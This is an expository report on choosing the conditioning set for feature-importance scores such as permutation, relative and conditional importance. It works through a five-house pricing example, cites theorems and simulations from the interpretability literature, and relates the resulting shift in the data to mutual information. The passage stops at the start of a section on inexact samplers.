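# Choosing the Conditioning Set in Feature-Importance Analysis

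## What are a feature-importance score and a conditioning set?

A feature-importance score is a number that describes how much the accuracy of a predictive model depends on one of its inputs. Researchers use these scores to study models that are too complicated to read directly, such as a forest of several hundred decision trees, and to find out which measured quantities are associated with an outcome. To compute one large family of scores, the analyst replaces the values of one input to a trained model and measures how much worse the model predicts. The substitutes may be random values, or they may keep the input's usual relationship with some of the other variables. The variables whose relationship with the input is preserved form the *conditioning set*. The same input can look indispensable to a model under one conditioning set and nearly irrelevant under another, so anyone who reports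 a score has chosen a set, whether or not they realize it.

A model here is a fixed function $f$ that takes several inputs, called features, and returns a prediction of a target $Y$. A loss function $L$ puts a number on the error of each prediction, for example the squared or the absolute difference between prediction and truth. The average of that number over the whole population is the expected loss. Analysts usually estimate it on test data, meaning rows that played no part in the training, because a flexible model can partly memorise the rows it learned from. (This is custom more than necessity: Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prove that the training rows can serve as well if the class of candidate models is simple enough for the size of the sample.)

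### Five houses

Suppose a model predicts the price of a house, in thousands of euros, as twice the floor area in square metres plus ten times the number of rooms. When the model is given the real floor areas of five test houses, its predictions miss the prices by 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0, an average absolute error of 4.

To score floor area, the analyst shuffles the column of areas and leaves the rooms, prices and model unchanged. The table shows one free shuffle, in which any house can receive any area, and one restricted shuffle, in which houses trade areas only with houses that have the same number of rooms.

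| House | Rooms | Area | Price | Prediction | Area after free shuffle | Prediction | Area after shuffle within room count | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30 | 75 | 70 | 150 | 310 | 40 | 90 |
| B | 1 | 40 | 85 | 90 | 170 | 350 | 30 | 70 |
| C | 6 | 150 | 355 | 360 | 30 | 120 | 160 | 380 |
| D | 6 | 160 | 385 | 380 | 40 | 140 | 170 | 400 |
| E | 6 | 170 | 400 | 400 | 160 | 380 | 150 | 360 |

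The free shuffle raises the average error from 4 to 200, so floor area scores 196. The restricted shuffle raises it from 4 to 22, so floor area scores 18. The first score is more than ten times the second, even though the model and the houses are the same in both calculations.

Most of the gap comes from unrealistic combinations of rooms and area. After the free shuffle, House C has six rooms in 30 square metres, and House A has a single room of 150 square metres. The model still predicts prices for such houses because its formula works for any pair of numbers. The four unrealistic houses contribute 980 of the total error of 1,000 in that column, and House E, which by chance received a plausible area, contributes the other 20. The restricted shuffle produces only realistic houses.

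The result of a single shuffle depends partly on chance. Fisher and colleagues remove this chance variation by averaging over every pairing of one row's value with another row's remaining data, which makes twenty pairings for five houses. The average error is 160 when values are exchanged freely and 23 when they are exchanged only between matching houses. The corresponding scores are 156 and 19.

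### Dependence and conditional dependence

Floor area is related to both price and the number of rooms. The free shuffle destroys both relationships, while the restricted shuffle keeps the one with rooms. Such a relationship is called dependence. Two variables $X$ and $Y$ are dependent if knowing $X$ changes what to expect of $Y$, so that $P(Y \mid X)$ differs from $P(Y)$. They are conditionally dependent given a third variable $Z$ if knowing $X$ still changes what to expect of $Y$ when $Z$ is already known, so that $P(Y \mid X, Z)$ differs from $P(Y \mid Z)$.

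*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) gives an example from a medical study by Silber and Rosenbaum. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also have more deaths. The complications need not cause the deaths, because some hospitals treat sicker patients, who are more likely both to have complications and to die. Among patients whose illness is about equally severe, the association between complications and mortality disappears. Complication rate and mortality are therefore dependent, but independent given severity. The complication rate helps predict mortality on its own, but adds little or nothing once severity is available.

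A feature can also be independent of the target on its own but dependent on it given another feature. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two independent fair coins and a target that equals one exactly when the coins differ. Knowing one coin leaves the probability that the target equals one at one half, so each coin alone is independent of the target. But once one coin is known, the other determines the target. Whether a feature and the target are dependent can therefore change with the other variables known, so the claim "floor area matters for price" is incomplete unless it specifies what else is known. In the table, area does matter given the number of rooms, because among the three six-room houses, the larger ones cost more.

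### The definition

Write $X_j$ for the feature of interest, the input under examination, and $R$ for the remaining features, all the other inputs that the model was trained on. The conditioning set $G$ holds the variables whose relationship with $X_j$ the analyst wants to preserve. The redrawn values, written $\tilde X_j^G$, take the place of $X_j$. König, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Feature Importance*, define the relative importance of $X_j$ as the expected loss with the redrawn values minus the expected loss with the original ones:

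$$\mathrm{RFI}_j^G = \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(Y, f(\tilde X_j^G, X_R)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(Y, f(X_j, X_R)\big)\big].$$

The redrawn values have to meet two conditions.

- **Distribution:** $\tilde X_j^G \sim P(X_j \mid X_G)$. For given values of the conditioning set, the redrawn values follow the distribution that the feature of interest really has there. If $G$ is the number of rooms, six-room houses receive areas typical of six-room houses.
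- **Independence:** $\tilde X_j^G \perp (Y, X_{R \setminus G}) \mid X_G$. Given the conditioning set, the redrawn values are independent of the target and of every remaining feature outside the set.

Both conditions are necessary. The original floor areas already have the right distribution for each number of rooms, so an analyst who checked only the distribution could leave the column untouched and report a score of zero. An analyst who checked only independence could write 100 square metres in every row. A constant is independent of everything, but it does not have the distribution of floor areas, and the rise in loss would depend on the arbitrary choice of 100. König and colleagues also require that $G$ exclude the target. If $G$ included the price, the replacement values would keep their relationship with the price, which the replacement is meant to break.

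Two choices of $G$ have their own names. If $G$ is empty, the redrawn values come from the feature's overall distribution and are independent of the target and all remaining features, as in the free shuffle. This gives permutation importance (PFI). If $G = R$, the set contains every remaining feature, so the redrawn values keep their relationship with all of them. This gives conditional importance (CFI).

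| Score | Conditioning set | Source of the redrawn values | Independent of |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFI | empty | $P(X_j)$ | $Y$ and all of $X_R$ |
| RFI | any chosen $G$ | $P(X_j \mid X_G)$ | $Y$ and $X_{R \setminus G}$, given $X_G$ |
| CFI | $R$ | $P(X_j \mid X_R)$ | $Y$, given $X_R$ |

The house model has only two features, so $R$ contains only the number of rooms. The restricted shuffle therefore already gives conditional importance, and no conditioning set lies between the empty set and $R$. If the model also used garden size, the same shuffle would give a relative importance with $G$ = {rooms}, because areas would keep their relationship with rooms but lose the one with gardens. Conditional importance would require houses that match in both rooms and garden size, and there may be no such pair among five houses. In general, an analyst has to estimate the conditional distribution with a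 procedure called a sampler, and the sampler's quality limits how large a conditioning set is practical. The number of possible sets also grows quickly with the number of remaining features. Ten remaining features give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sets, each with its own score for the same input of the same model.

### How the definitions came about

The free shuffle goes back to Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001), which used it only for random forests. A random forest trains each of its decision trees on a random sample of the rows, and the rows left out serve as that tree's test data. Breiman shuffled one feature in those rows, compared the share of correct predictions before and after, and averaged the difference over the trees.

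Strobl and colleagues objected that this procedure gives inflated scores to features that correlate with influential ones. They proposed shuffling only within groups of similar rows. They took the borders of the groups from the cutpoints that each tree had learned, so that continuous features could define groups as well as categorical ones. They left the choice of which features should define the groups fairly open. They considered using all the others "overcautious". In their simulations they used those whose correlation with the feature of interest was at least 0.2, and they suggested that users could also pick the set themselves. So sets between the two extremes, no other features and all of them, existed in 2008, but without a name or a theory. The letter *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* describes the free shuffle's high scores for merely correlated features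 as "not outright wrong", on the grounds that there is more than one concept of importance when features are correlated.

Fisher and colleagues extended the idea beyond forests with "model reliance", which applies to any fixed model. They define it as a property of the whole population, to be estimated from a sample, and point out that Strobl and colleagues had given a procedure without saying what quantity it estimates. They use the ratio of the two losses instead of the difference (for the five houses, 160 divided by 4, or 40), though they show that many of their results are similar either way. They also define a conditional version. In their example, a model predicts promotions from age and accumulated wealth. Because the two are correlated, one may want to know how much the model relies on information that only wealth provides. They briefly suggest conditioning on a subset of features,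 such as those one believes causally affect the feature of interest.

König and colleagues turned that suggestion into the general definition above and worked out what it implies. They also let $G$ contain variables that the model was not trained on. In one of their simulations, a linear model predicts the target from three features, but the training data lack a common cause of two of these features and the target. If an auditor later obtains the missing variable and adds it to the conditioning set, the score vanishes for the feature that was related to the target only through this common cause, even though that feature has a substantial coefficient in the model. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an R package, still defines all three scores in the same form.

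### Explaining a model and explaining the data

People use these scores for two purposes. Some want to learn about a particular model. Fisher and colleagues, for instance, ask how far COMPAS, a proprietary model that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, relies on race and sex. That question would make sense even if COMPAS were a bad model. Others care about the model only as a stand-in for the process that produced the data, and Ewald and colleagues argue that in many scenarios this is the real interest.

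The house example shows how much the answers can differ. Another analyst might fit a model that ignores floor area and predicts the price as 20 plus 60 times the number of rooms. Its average error on the same five houses is 12, which is worse than 4 but small relative to the prices. Floor area scores exactly zero for this model under every conditioning set, because changing the area doesn't change the prediction. That score is correct for the model but false as a description of houses. Fisher and colleagues stress that many models often predict about equally well while relying on different features, so a score from any one of them is weak evidence about the data.

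Burk and colleagues place a third target, the *learner*, between these two. The learner is the training procedure together with the models it tends to produce. Analysts study it by retraining the model on resampled data and examining the scores across repetitions. To study the data themselves, they would ideally use the loss-optimal model, which has the lowest achievable expected loss. Under squared loss, this model predicts the mean of the target variable given the features. Nobody has the loss-optimal model in practice, so analysts approximate it with the strongest predictor they can train.

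Questions about the data also differ in what is assumed known. Ewald and colleagues imagine a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers and a disease outcome. The doctor may ask which biomarkers are associated with the disease at all (dependence given no other biomarkers). She may also ask whether a certain biomarker is still needed for the best possible prediction when all the others are available (dependence given all the others), or whether a particular handful of other biomarkers could replace it (dependence given a chosen set). According to Ewald and colleagues, no single importance score can give insight into more than one of these questions.

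## What does the score measure for a given conditioning set?

The doctor can't always infer from a score above zero that a biomarker is associated with the disease, or from a score of zero that it isn't. Whether each inference is valid depends on the conditioning set, the model and the loss. König and colleagues prove the theorem from which most of the valid inferences follow.

### What a non-zero score requires

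Their Theorem 1 gives two conditions that must both be true whenever $\mathrm{RFI}_j^G \neq 0$. One concerns the data:

$$X_j \not\perp (Y, X_{R\setminus G}) \mid X_G.$$

Given the conditioning set, the feature of interest must still carry information about the target, about the unconditioned features $X_{R\setminus G}$, or about some combination of the two. The other condition concerns the model:

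$$\tilde X_j^G \not\perp f(\tilde X_j^G, X_R) \mid X_R.$$

A feature can have a nonzero score only if the model's output changes when the feature's values are redrawn and the remaining features are held fixed. Floor area therefore scored zero under every conditioning set for the house model that ignores it.

The proof assumes that a condition fails and shows that the score must then be zero. Lemma 1 does this for the data. If $X_j$ is independent of the target and the unconditioned features given $X_G$, the observed distribution factorises:

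$$P(X_j, Y, X_{R\setminus G}, X_G) = P(X_j \mid X_G)\,P(Y, X_{R\setminus G}, X_G).$$

By definition, the redrawn values also have the right-hand side as their joint distribution with the target and the remaining features. The observed and redrawn data therefore have the same distribution, and because the same model is applied to both, the two expected losses are equal.

This argument doesn't require a good model, so a score of zero cannot show that a model ignores an input. For example, a badly overfitted model might multiply a column of pure noise by five and add the result to its prediction. Its predictions would be poor, but they would be just as poor on average with fresh noise in the column, so the expected score would be zero.

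Lemma 2 deals with the model. Suppose that, with the remaining features fixed, the model's output is the same for every value the redrawing can produce. Replacing the original value then leaves the prediction unchanged, because the original value is always one that the redrawing can produce. If a floor area occurs in houses with certain values of all the remaining features, it also occurs in houses with those values of the features in $G$. Formally, $P(x_j \mid x_G, x_{R\setminus G}) > 0$ implies $P(x_j \mid x_G) > 0$. The converse is false, as the free shuffle of the five houses showed. (The published proof twice states the inclusion between the two distributions the wrong way round, but it derives the implication used here.)

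### A score without a link to the target

Knowing $X_j$ can change what to expect of the target and the unconditioned features in two ways. It can change the distribution of $Y$, or it can change the distribution of the unconditioned features once $Y$ is known. The data condition in Theorem 1 is therefore equivalent to

$$\big(X_j \not\perp Y \mid X_G\big) \quad\text{or}\quad \big(X_j \not\perp X_{R\setminus G} \mid X_G, Y\big).$$

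For conditional feature importance (CFI), $G$ contains all the remaining features, so the target is the only variable left for $X_j$ to depend on. A non-zero CFI therefore always implies that $X_j$ and $Y$ are dependent given the other features. With a smaller $G$, dependence among the features can be enough to make the score non-zero.

In an example from Ewald and colleagues, $X_1$ is standard normal, $X_2$ is an exact copy of it, and the target $Y$ is standard normal and independent of both. The model is $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$. On real data the features cancel, so the prediction is always zero and the expected squared loss is $\mathbb{E}[Y^2] = 1$. No model can do better, because neither feature carries any information about $Y$.

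Now redraw $X_1$ with an empty conditioning set. The new values are independent of $X_2$, so they no longer cancel it, and the expected loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \tilde X_1 + X_2)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathrm{Var}(\tilde X_1) + \mathrm{Var}(X_2) = 3.$$

PFI is $3 - 1 = 2$. CFI redraws $X_1$ from its distribution given $X_2$. Since $X_1$ always equals $X_2$, the redrawn column is identical to the original, and the score is 0. Multiplying the model by a constant $c$ would change no prediction on real data, but it would change PFI to $2c^2$. PFI can therefore be arbitrarily large for a feature that is unrelated to the target.

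Dependence among the features can also reflect a genuine joint effect rather than an artefact of this kind. In the earlier example of the two coins (the XOR function), neither coin alone is related to the target, but once the target is known, one coin determines the other, which satisfies the condition on the right. A model that computes XOR loses accuracy when either coin is redrawn, as it should, because predicting the target requires both. A positive PFI does not distinguish this joint effect from a useless pair of cancelling terms, since both satisfy the same condition.

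### Inferring dependence from a score

Ewald and colleagues turn the theorem into rules for drawing conclusions from scores. For non-zero scores, they add an assumption that rules out dependence among the features as the explanation. For zero scores, they also need a model that is optimal under cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Such a model reproduces the whole distribution of the target given the features, whereas a model can be optimal under squared loss by getting only the mean of that distribution right.

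| Score | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| PFI ≠ 0 | $X_j \perp X_R \mid Y$ | $X_j \not\perp Y$ |
| RFI ≠ 0 | $X_j \perp X_{R\setminus G} \mid X_G, Y$ | $X_j \not\perp Y \mid X_G$ |
| CFI ≠ 0 | none | $X_j \not\perp Y \mid X_R$ |
| PFI = 0 | cross-entropy-optimal model, $X_j \perp X_R$, and $X_j \perp X_R \mid Y$ | $X_j \perp Y$ |
| RFI = 0 | cross-entropy-optimal model, $X_j \perp X_{R\setminus G} \mid X_G$, and $X_j \perp X_{R\setminus G} \mid X_G, Y$ | $X_j \perp Y \mid X_G$ |
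| CFI = 0 | cross-entropy-optimal model | $X_j \perp Y \mid X_R$ |

Features that are independent of each other can still violate the assumption for a non-zero PFI, as the coins show. Suppose floor area and number of rooms are unrelated in a town, but both raise the price. Among houses that cost the same, those with more rooms will tend to have less floor area, so the two features are dependent given the price. The same thing happens whenever several features add up to the target, as they usually do in regression. The rule for a non-zero CFI needs no such assumption and holds for bad models as well as good ones, but it requires the redrawn values to come from the exact conditional distribution.

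Without the extra assumptions, a zero score does not establish that a feature is independent of $Y$ given the conditioning set. The model may have missed a relationship, like the house model that ignored floor area. Even a loss-optimal model can leave out a relevant feature. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, $X_2$ sets the mean of $Y$, while $X_1$ affects only its spread. The best prediction under squared loss is $x_2$, which doesn't use $X_1$. $X_1$ therefore scores zero for every conditioning set, even though it is dependent on $Y$ given any of them. König and colleagues add that testing for conditional independence is provably hard in general, so it would be surprising if a zero score could easily establish it. Burk and colleagues also warn that these scores measure a model's reliance on a feature under a particular way of replacing its values, and are not equivalent to generic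 measures of dependence.

### The size of the score under squared loss

Theorem 1 distinguishes only zero from non-zero. The size of the score also has an exact meaning under squared loss, if two things are true: the model is loss-optimal, so that $f(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, and $G$ contains only features that the model uses as inputs. Write $\tilde f$ for $f(\tilde X_j^G, X_R)$, the prediction after redrawing, and $f$ for the original prediction. Adding and subtracting $f$ inside the square gives

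$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - \tilde f)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(Y - f)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(f - \tilde f)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(Y - f)(f - \tilde f)].$$

The last term is zero. The sampler produces the new value from $X_G$ and fresh randomness, so for anyone who already knows $X$, the new value contains no further information about $Y$. And given $X$, the error $Y - f$ averages to zero. Subtracting the original loss leaves

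$$\mathrm{RFI}_j^G = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(f(X) - f(\tilde X_j^G, X_R)\big)^2\big].$$

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) carry out this derivation for CFI in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, and the same steps work for any $G$ within $R$. For a loss-optimal model, the target drops out of the formula, and the score is the average squared change in the predictions. For cross-entropy, the corresponding score is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of difference that is zero only for identical distributions) between the predicted distributions before and after redrawing, a result Ewald and colleagues use in their proofs.

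Suppose now that $X_j$ enters the model additively, so that $f(x) = f_j(x_j) + h(x_R)$. The term $h$ cancels, and what remains is the difference between $f_j(X_j)$ and $f_j(\tilde X_j^G)$. Given $X_G$, these are two independent draws from one distribution, and the squared difference between two such draws is on average twice their variance. Hence

$$\mathrm{RFI}_j^G = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f_j(X_j) \mid X_G)\big],$$

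and for a linear term $b\,x_j$ this becomes $2b^2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(X_j \mid X_G)]$. The score is a property of the model, $b^2$, multiplied by a property of the data, the variation in $X_j$ that the conditioning set leaves unexplained. Take two normal features with variance 1 and a coefficient of 1 on the feature of interest. PFI is 2 whatever their correlation. CFI is 0.38 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.04 at a correlation of 0.99, with the same coefficient throughout. In an additive model of this kind, enlarging the conditioning set within $R$ can lower the score or leave it unchanged but never raise it, because extra information cannot increase the expected conditional variance.

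A simulation by Ewald and colleagues shows that CFI can be very small for a feature that directly determines the target. They generate $X_4$ as $X_3$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the target as $X_4 + X_5 + X_4X_5$ plus a little noise. $X_4$ is associated with the target even given all the other features, because the target is computed from it and $X_3$ is only an approximate substitute. However, they describe $X_5$ as the only such feature, and in their results CFI picks out $X_5$ alone. For the loss-optimal model, the formula gives $X_4$ a PFI of 4.04 but a CFI of 0.04, which is easy to mistake for zero in a bar chart beside $X_5$'s CFI of 4.02.

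The formula also requires $G$ to contain only the model's own features. In König and colleagues' simulation of the missing common cause, the feature whose score vanishes has a coefficient of 0.67 and, given the cause, a variance of 0.25. The formula would give $2 \times 0.67^2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.22$, but the score is zero by Lemma 1. The redrawn values carry information about the cause that the model's features lack, so they correlate with the model's errors, and the last term of the expansion is −0.22.

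The factor of two may look like an accident of bookkeeping, but it has a simple source. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026), which studies how choices in a data analysis affect its result, arrives at the same factor for PFI with independent inputs. Reyero Lobo and colleagues use it to connect CFI to refitting importance (LOCO, for "leave one covariate out"), the rise in loss when the analyst trains the model again without $X_j$. The best model without $X_j$ predicts the average of $f(X)$ given the remaining features. Its predictions differ from the full model's by the distance of one draw from its mean, whereas CFI compares two draws with each other. Under squared loss and with optimal models, CFI is therefore exactly twice LOCO. Half of CFI, $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(f(X) \mid X_R)]$, is also known as the total Sobol index. (The first definition that Reyero Lobo and colleagues list has $Y$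 in place of $f(X)$, which would add the noise in the target to every feature's score. Their proofs use the correct form.)

For models that aren't additive, the score splits into three parts. Given all the remaining features, the original and the redrawn value are independent, and the average squared difference between two independent quantities is the sum of their variances plus the squared difference of their means:

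$$\mathrm{RFI}_j^G = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid X_R)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\tilde f \mid X_R)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid X_R] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde f \mid X_R]\big)^2\big].$$

*MDA for random forests* (2021) finds that the limit of Breiman's permutation score contains the two variance terms, and that the variance over redrawn data can stay high when $X_j$ is strongly correlated with the other features. The variance over observed data does not depend on $G$ and equals half of CFI. So for a loss-optimal model under squared loss, the score is at least half of CFI for any conditioning set within $R$, and PFI is positive whenever CFI is.

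### What does permutation importance detect?

That last result bears on an open disagreement about whether PFI can be used to study conditional association. Ewald and colleagues link PFI to unconditional association, under the independence assumptions in the table, and conclude that it is unsuitable for this purpose. Reyero Lobo and colleagues claim that the PFI of the loss-optimal model is zero exactly when $X_j$ is independent of $Y$ given all the remaining features. They reason that an optimal model does not use a feature that adds nothing to the others, so replacing its values does not increase the loss, however they are replaced. In regression they assume that the features influence the target only through its mean, which excludes the example with the spread, and they also assume that no feature is an exact function of the others.

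Two cases show how the two kinds of association differ. In the first, $Y = X_1$ with variance 1, $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance 0.01, and the optimal model is $f(x) = x_1$. The second is XOR with a model that computes it perfectly. The scores below are for squared loss.

| Case | Feature | Dependent on $Y$ by itself | Dependent on $Y$ given the other feature | PFI | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
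| Noisy copy | $X_1$ | yes | yes | 2 | 0.02 |
| Noisy copy | $X_2$ | yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | either coin | no | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In both examples, PFI is positive exactly where the feature matters given the other one. It doesn't detect the noisy copy's strong association with the target, and it is positive for coins that have no such association. These cases don't contradict the rules of Ewald and colleagues, because the assumptions fail in both: the copy isn't independent of the original, and the coins are dependent given the target. But they do count against loosely describing PFI as a measure of unconditional association. Reyero Lobo and colleagues add that the assumptions and conclusion of the rule for a zero PFI together make $X_j$ independent of the target and all the other features jointly. So wherever the rule establishes unconditional independence, conditional independence also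 follows.

Their claim is about optimal models, and it can fail even for models that are nearly optimal. Suppose training in the noisy-copy case spreads the weight evenly and produces $f(x) = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$. The expected loss is 0.0025 on a target with variance 1, so few analysts would look for a better model. Yet the PFI of $X_2$ is 0.5, the same as that of $X_1$. The CFI of $X_2$ is still exactly zero, since Lemma 1 holds for any model.

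Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested whether real training procedures behave like this by running about a dozen kinds of model on simulated data, with correlations of up to 0.9 between features. Features that were irrelevant given the others had negligible PFI, except in neural networks and nearest-neighbour models, which gave some of them small positive scores when correlations were high. They also added an artificial feature to a dataset of daily bicycle rentals. It had a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the real features, and its PFI was also about zero. This is decent evidence that training filters out redundant features at such correlations.

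Ewald and colleagues' simulation contains a much more similar pair of features. Its $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, and neither is related to the target. A linear model with interactions, trained on 7,000 rows, explains 99.7% of the variance in the test data but includes the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. This term is practically zero on unshuffled data. Under free shuffling it adds about $2 \times 0.36^2 \approx 0.26$ to the PFI of each feature, while it adds less than one millionth to CFI. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that this is a failure of estimation and not of PFI itself. A rough calculation supports them, because with features this similar the standard error of each coefficient is about 1.2, so a value of 0.36 could easily arise by chance. They are right that the problem disappears with unlimited data, but reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take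 about a hundred million rows, and an analyst with 7,000 still gets a positive score for two irrelevant features.

The claim also has a gap that more data would not close, because optimality constrains a model only on inputs that occur. The model $x_1 - x_2$ in the exact-copy example is loss-optimal, and its PFI is 2. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude exact copies by assumption, but combinations of feature values can be missing even when no feature is a function of the others. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) states the additional condition that PFI needs, "support positivity", which requires the shuffled inputs to lie within the range of combinations that the data can produce. Housing data don't meet this condition. Floor area is not a function of the number of rooms, but no house has six rooms in 30 square metres, so a model can be optimal for every house that exists and still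 predict any price for that combination.

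## Why does a smaller set test the model on unseen inputs?

The free shuffle put six rooms into 30 square metres because it assigned areas without regard to the number of rooms. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give a starker example. If a model uses gender and pregnancy status and an analyst shuffles pregnancy status freely, the model must predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. They also plot two features, each uniform between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The real points lie near the diagonal of the unit square, and shuffling spreads them across the whole square.

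Statisticians call evaluating a model on rare or absent combinations of feature values *extrapolation*. A conditioning set limits extrapolation by preserving some of the relationships among the features. It limits extrapolation more when its variables are more informative about the feature of interest.

### The redrawn distribution

Any joint distribution of the features splits into the distribution of the remaining features and the distribution of $X_j$ given them:

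$$p(x_j, x_R) = p(x_j \mid x_R)\,p(x_R).$$

Redrawing leaves the remaining features as they are and takes the new value of $X_j$ from its distribution given the conditioning set. If $G$ lies within $R$, the redrawn distribution is therefore

$$q_G(x_j, x_R) = p(x_j \mid x_G)\,p(x_R).$$

The two differ only in the first factor. If the house model also uses garden size but $G$ contains only the number of rooms, a terraced house can receive the area of a villa with the same number of rooms. The model must then predict a price for a house with a villa's area and a terraced house's tiny garden. If $G = R$, the two factors are identical, and every redrawn house is of a kind found in the data.

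### Measuring the shift

The mutual information of two variables is the average amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. An equivalent definition, which *MINE* (2018), a paper on estimating the quantity with neural networks, also gives, compares the joint distribution with what it would be if the variables were independent:

$$I(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(X,Z)}{p(X)\,p(Z)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(X \mid Z)}{p(X)}\right].$$

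Two normal variables with correlation $\rho$ have mutual information $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2)$, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. This is 0.14 nats at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.83 nats at 0.9, and it grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over draws from $p$. Take $p$ as the observed distribution and $q_G$ as the redrawn one, and call the divergence between them the *shift*. The factor $p(x_R)$ cancels, and dividing the top and bottom of the remaining fraction by $p(X_j)$ splits it in two:

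$$
\begin{aligned}
D(p\,\|\,q_G) &= \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(X_j \mid X_R)}{p(X_j \mid X_G)}\right] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(X_j \mid X_R)}{p(X_j)}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(X_j \mid X_G)}{p(X_j)}\right] \\
&= I(X_j;X_R) - I(X_j;X_G).
\end{aligned}
$$

The shift is the information that all the remaining features carry about $X_j$, minus the part that the conditioning set carries. It is largest for PFI, because the conditioning set is empty and the second term is zero. CFI conditions on all the remaining features, so the two terms are equal and there is no shift.

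Mukherjee, Asnani and Kannan (2019), in *CCMI*, state the same identity in general form, without reference to feature importance. In the notation used here, the difference equals the conditional mutual information $I(X_j; X_{R\setminus G} \mid X_G)$, which measures how much the features outside the set still reveal about $X_j$ once the set is known. To estimate this quantity from data, they need samples from the distribution that this report calls the redrawn distribution. One way they get these samples is by swapping values between rows that are similar in the conditioning variables, much like the restricted shuffle of the houses.

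If an analyst adds features $N$ from $R$ to the set, the shift falls by $I(X_j; X_N \mid X_G)$. *Nonparametric Bayes inference on conditional independence* (2014) notes that conditional mutual information is never negative and in general is zero only under conditional independence. So a larger set can't increase the shift. When the added features are independent of $X_j$ given the old set, König and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that the score stays the same too, because the redrawn values have the same joint distribution with everything else whether or not the set includes the new features.

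The formula holds only when $G$ lies within $R$. In König and colleagues' simulation of the missing common cause, the cause carries 0.805 nats of information about the feature whose score vanishes, while the model's other features carry 0.255. The formula would give a shift of −0.55 nats, which is impossible because the shift is a divergence and cannot be negative. The true shift is zero, because the feature is independent of the others given the cause.

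So far the comparison covers only the features. If it also includes the target, the divergence becomes

$$I(X_j; Y, X_{R\setminus G} \mid X_G) = I(X_j; X_{R\setminus G} \mid X_G) + I(X_j; Y \mid X_R).$$

The left-hand side is positive exactly when the data condition of Theorem 1 holds. On the right, the first term is the shift, and the second is the information about the target that only $X_j$ provides. The second term doesn't depend on $G$, so redrawing destroys all of that information whichever set the analyst chooses. The choice of set only determines how much of the feature's relationship with the other features is also destroyed.

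### Which variable matters more than how many

Ewald and colleagues say that the number of dependencies that can lead to extrapolation falls as the conditioning set comes closer to containing all the remaining features. This is true when features are added to a set one at a time, but the number of features in a set is a poor predictor of how much shift remains.

Let $X_1$ be a normal variable with variance 1. Let $X_2$ be $X_1$ plus independent normal noise of variance 1, and let $X_3$ be $X_1$ plus independent normal noise of variance 0.1. $X_2$ is a rough substitute for $X_1$, and $X_3$ is a close one. The target is $X_1$ plus noise, so the model that minimizes squared loss has a coefficient of 1 on $X_1$ and 0 on $X_2$ and $X_3$. The formula for additive models then gives $X_1$ a score of twice its variance given the conditioning set.

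For normal variables, the reciprocals of the variances add. The sum starts at 1, $X_2$ adds $1/1 = 1$, and $X_3$ adds $1/0.1 = 10$, so the variance of $X_1$ given both is $1/(1+1+10) = 1/12$. The mutual information between $X_1$ and a set is half the logarithm of the corresponding sum, so $X_2$ and $X_3$ together carry $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 12 = 1.24$ nats of information about $X_1$.

| Conditioning set | Variance of $X_1$ given the set | Score of $X_1$ | Shift (nats) | Inputs with $X_1$ and $X_3$ more than 0.95 apart |
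|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 2.00 | 1.24 | 51% |
| {$X_2$} | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 37% |
| {$X_3$} | 0.091 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.3% |
| {$X_2$, $X_3$} | 0.083 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.3% |

The last column shows the share of rows where $X_1$ and $X_3$ differ by more than 0.95, which is three standard deviations of the noise between them. This is easier to interpret than nats. The share is about 0.3% in the real data and about half after a free redraw.

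Adding $X_2$ to the empty set removes 0.35 nats of the shift, while adding $X_3$ removes 1.20 nats, or 96% of it. Once $X_3$ is in the set, adding $X_2$ removes only another 0.04 nats. We would need ten features as noisy as $X_2$, with independent noise, to get as much information about $X_1$ as $X_3$ provides alone. Conditioning on nine of those ten would leave a larger shift than conditioning only on $X_3$. König and colleagues likewise note that the sampler can reconstruct the feature of interest well if the set contains a nearly perfect correlate of it.

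For a linear model with normal features, the shift is half the logarithm of the ratio of the score to CFI. For the empty set, this gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2.00/0.167) = 1.24$, which matches the table. So an analyst can't reduce the extrapolation without also reducing the score.

### When the sampler is inexact

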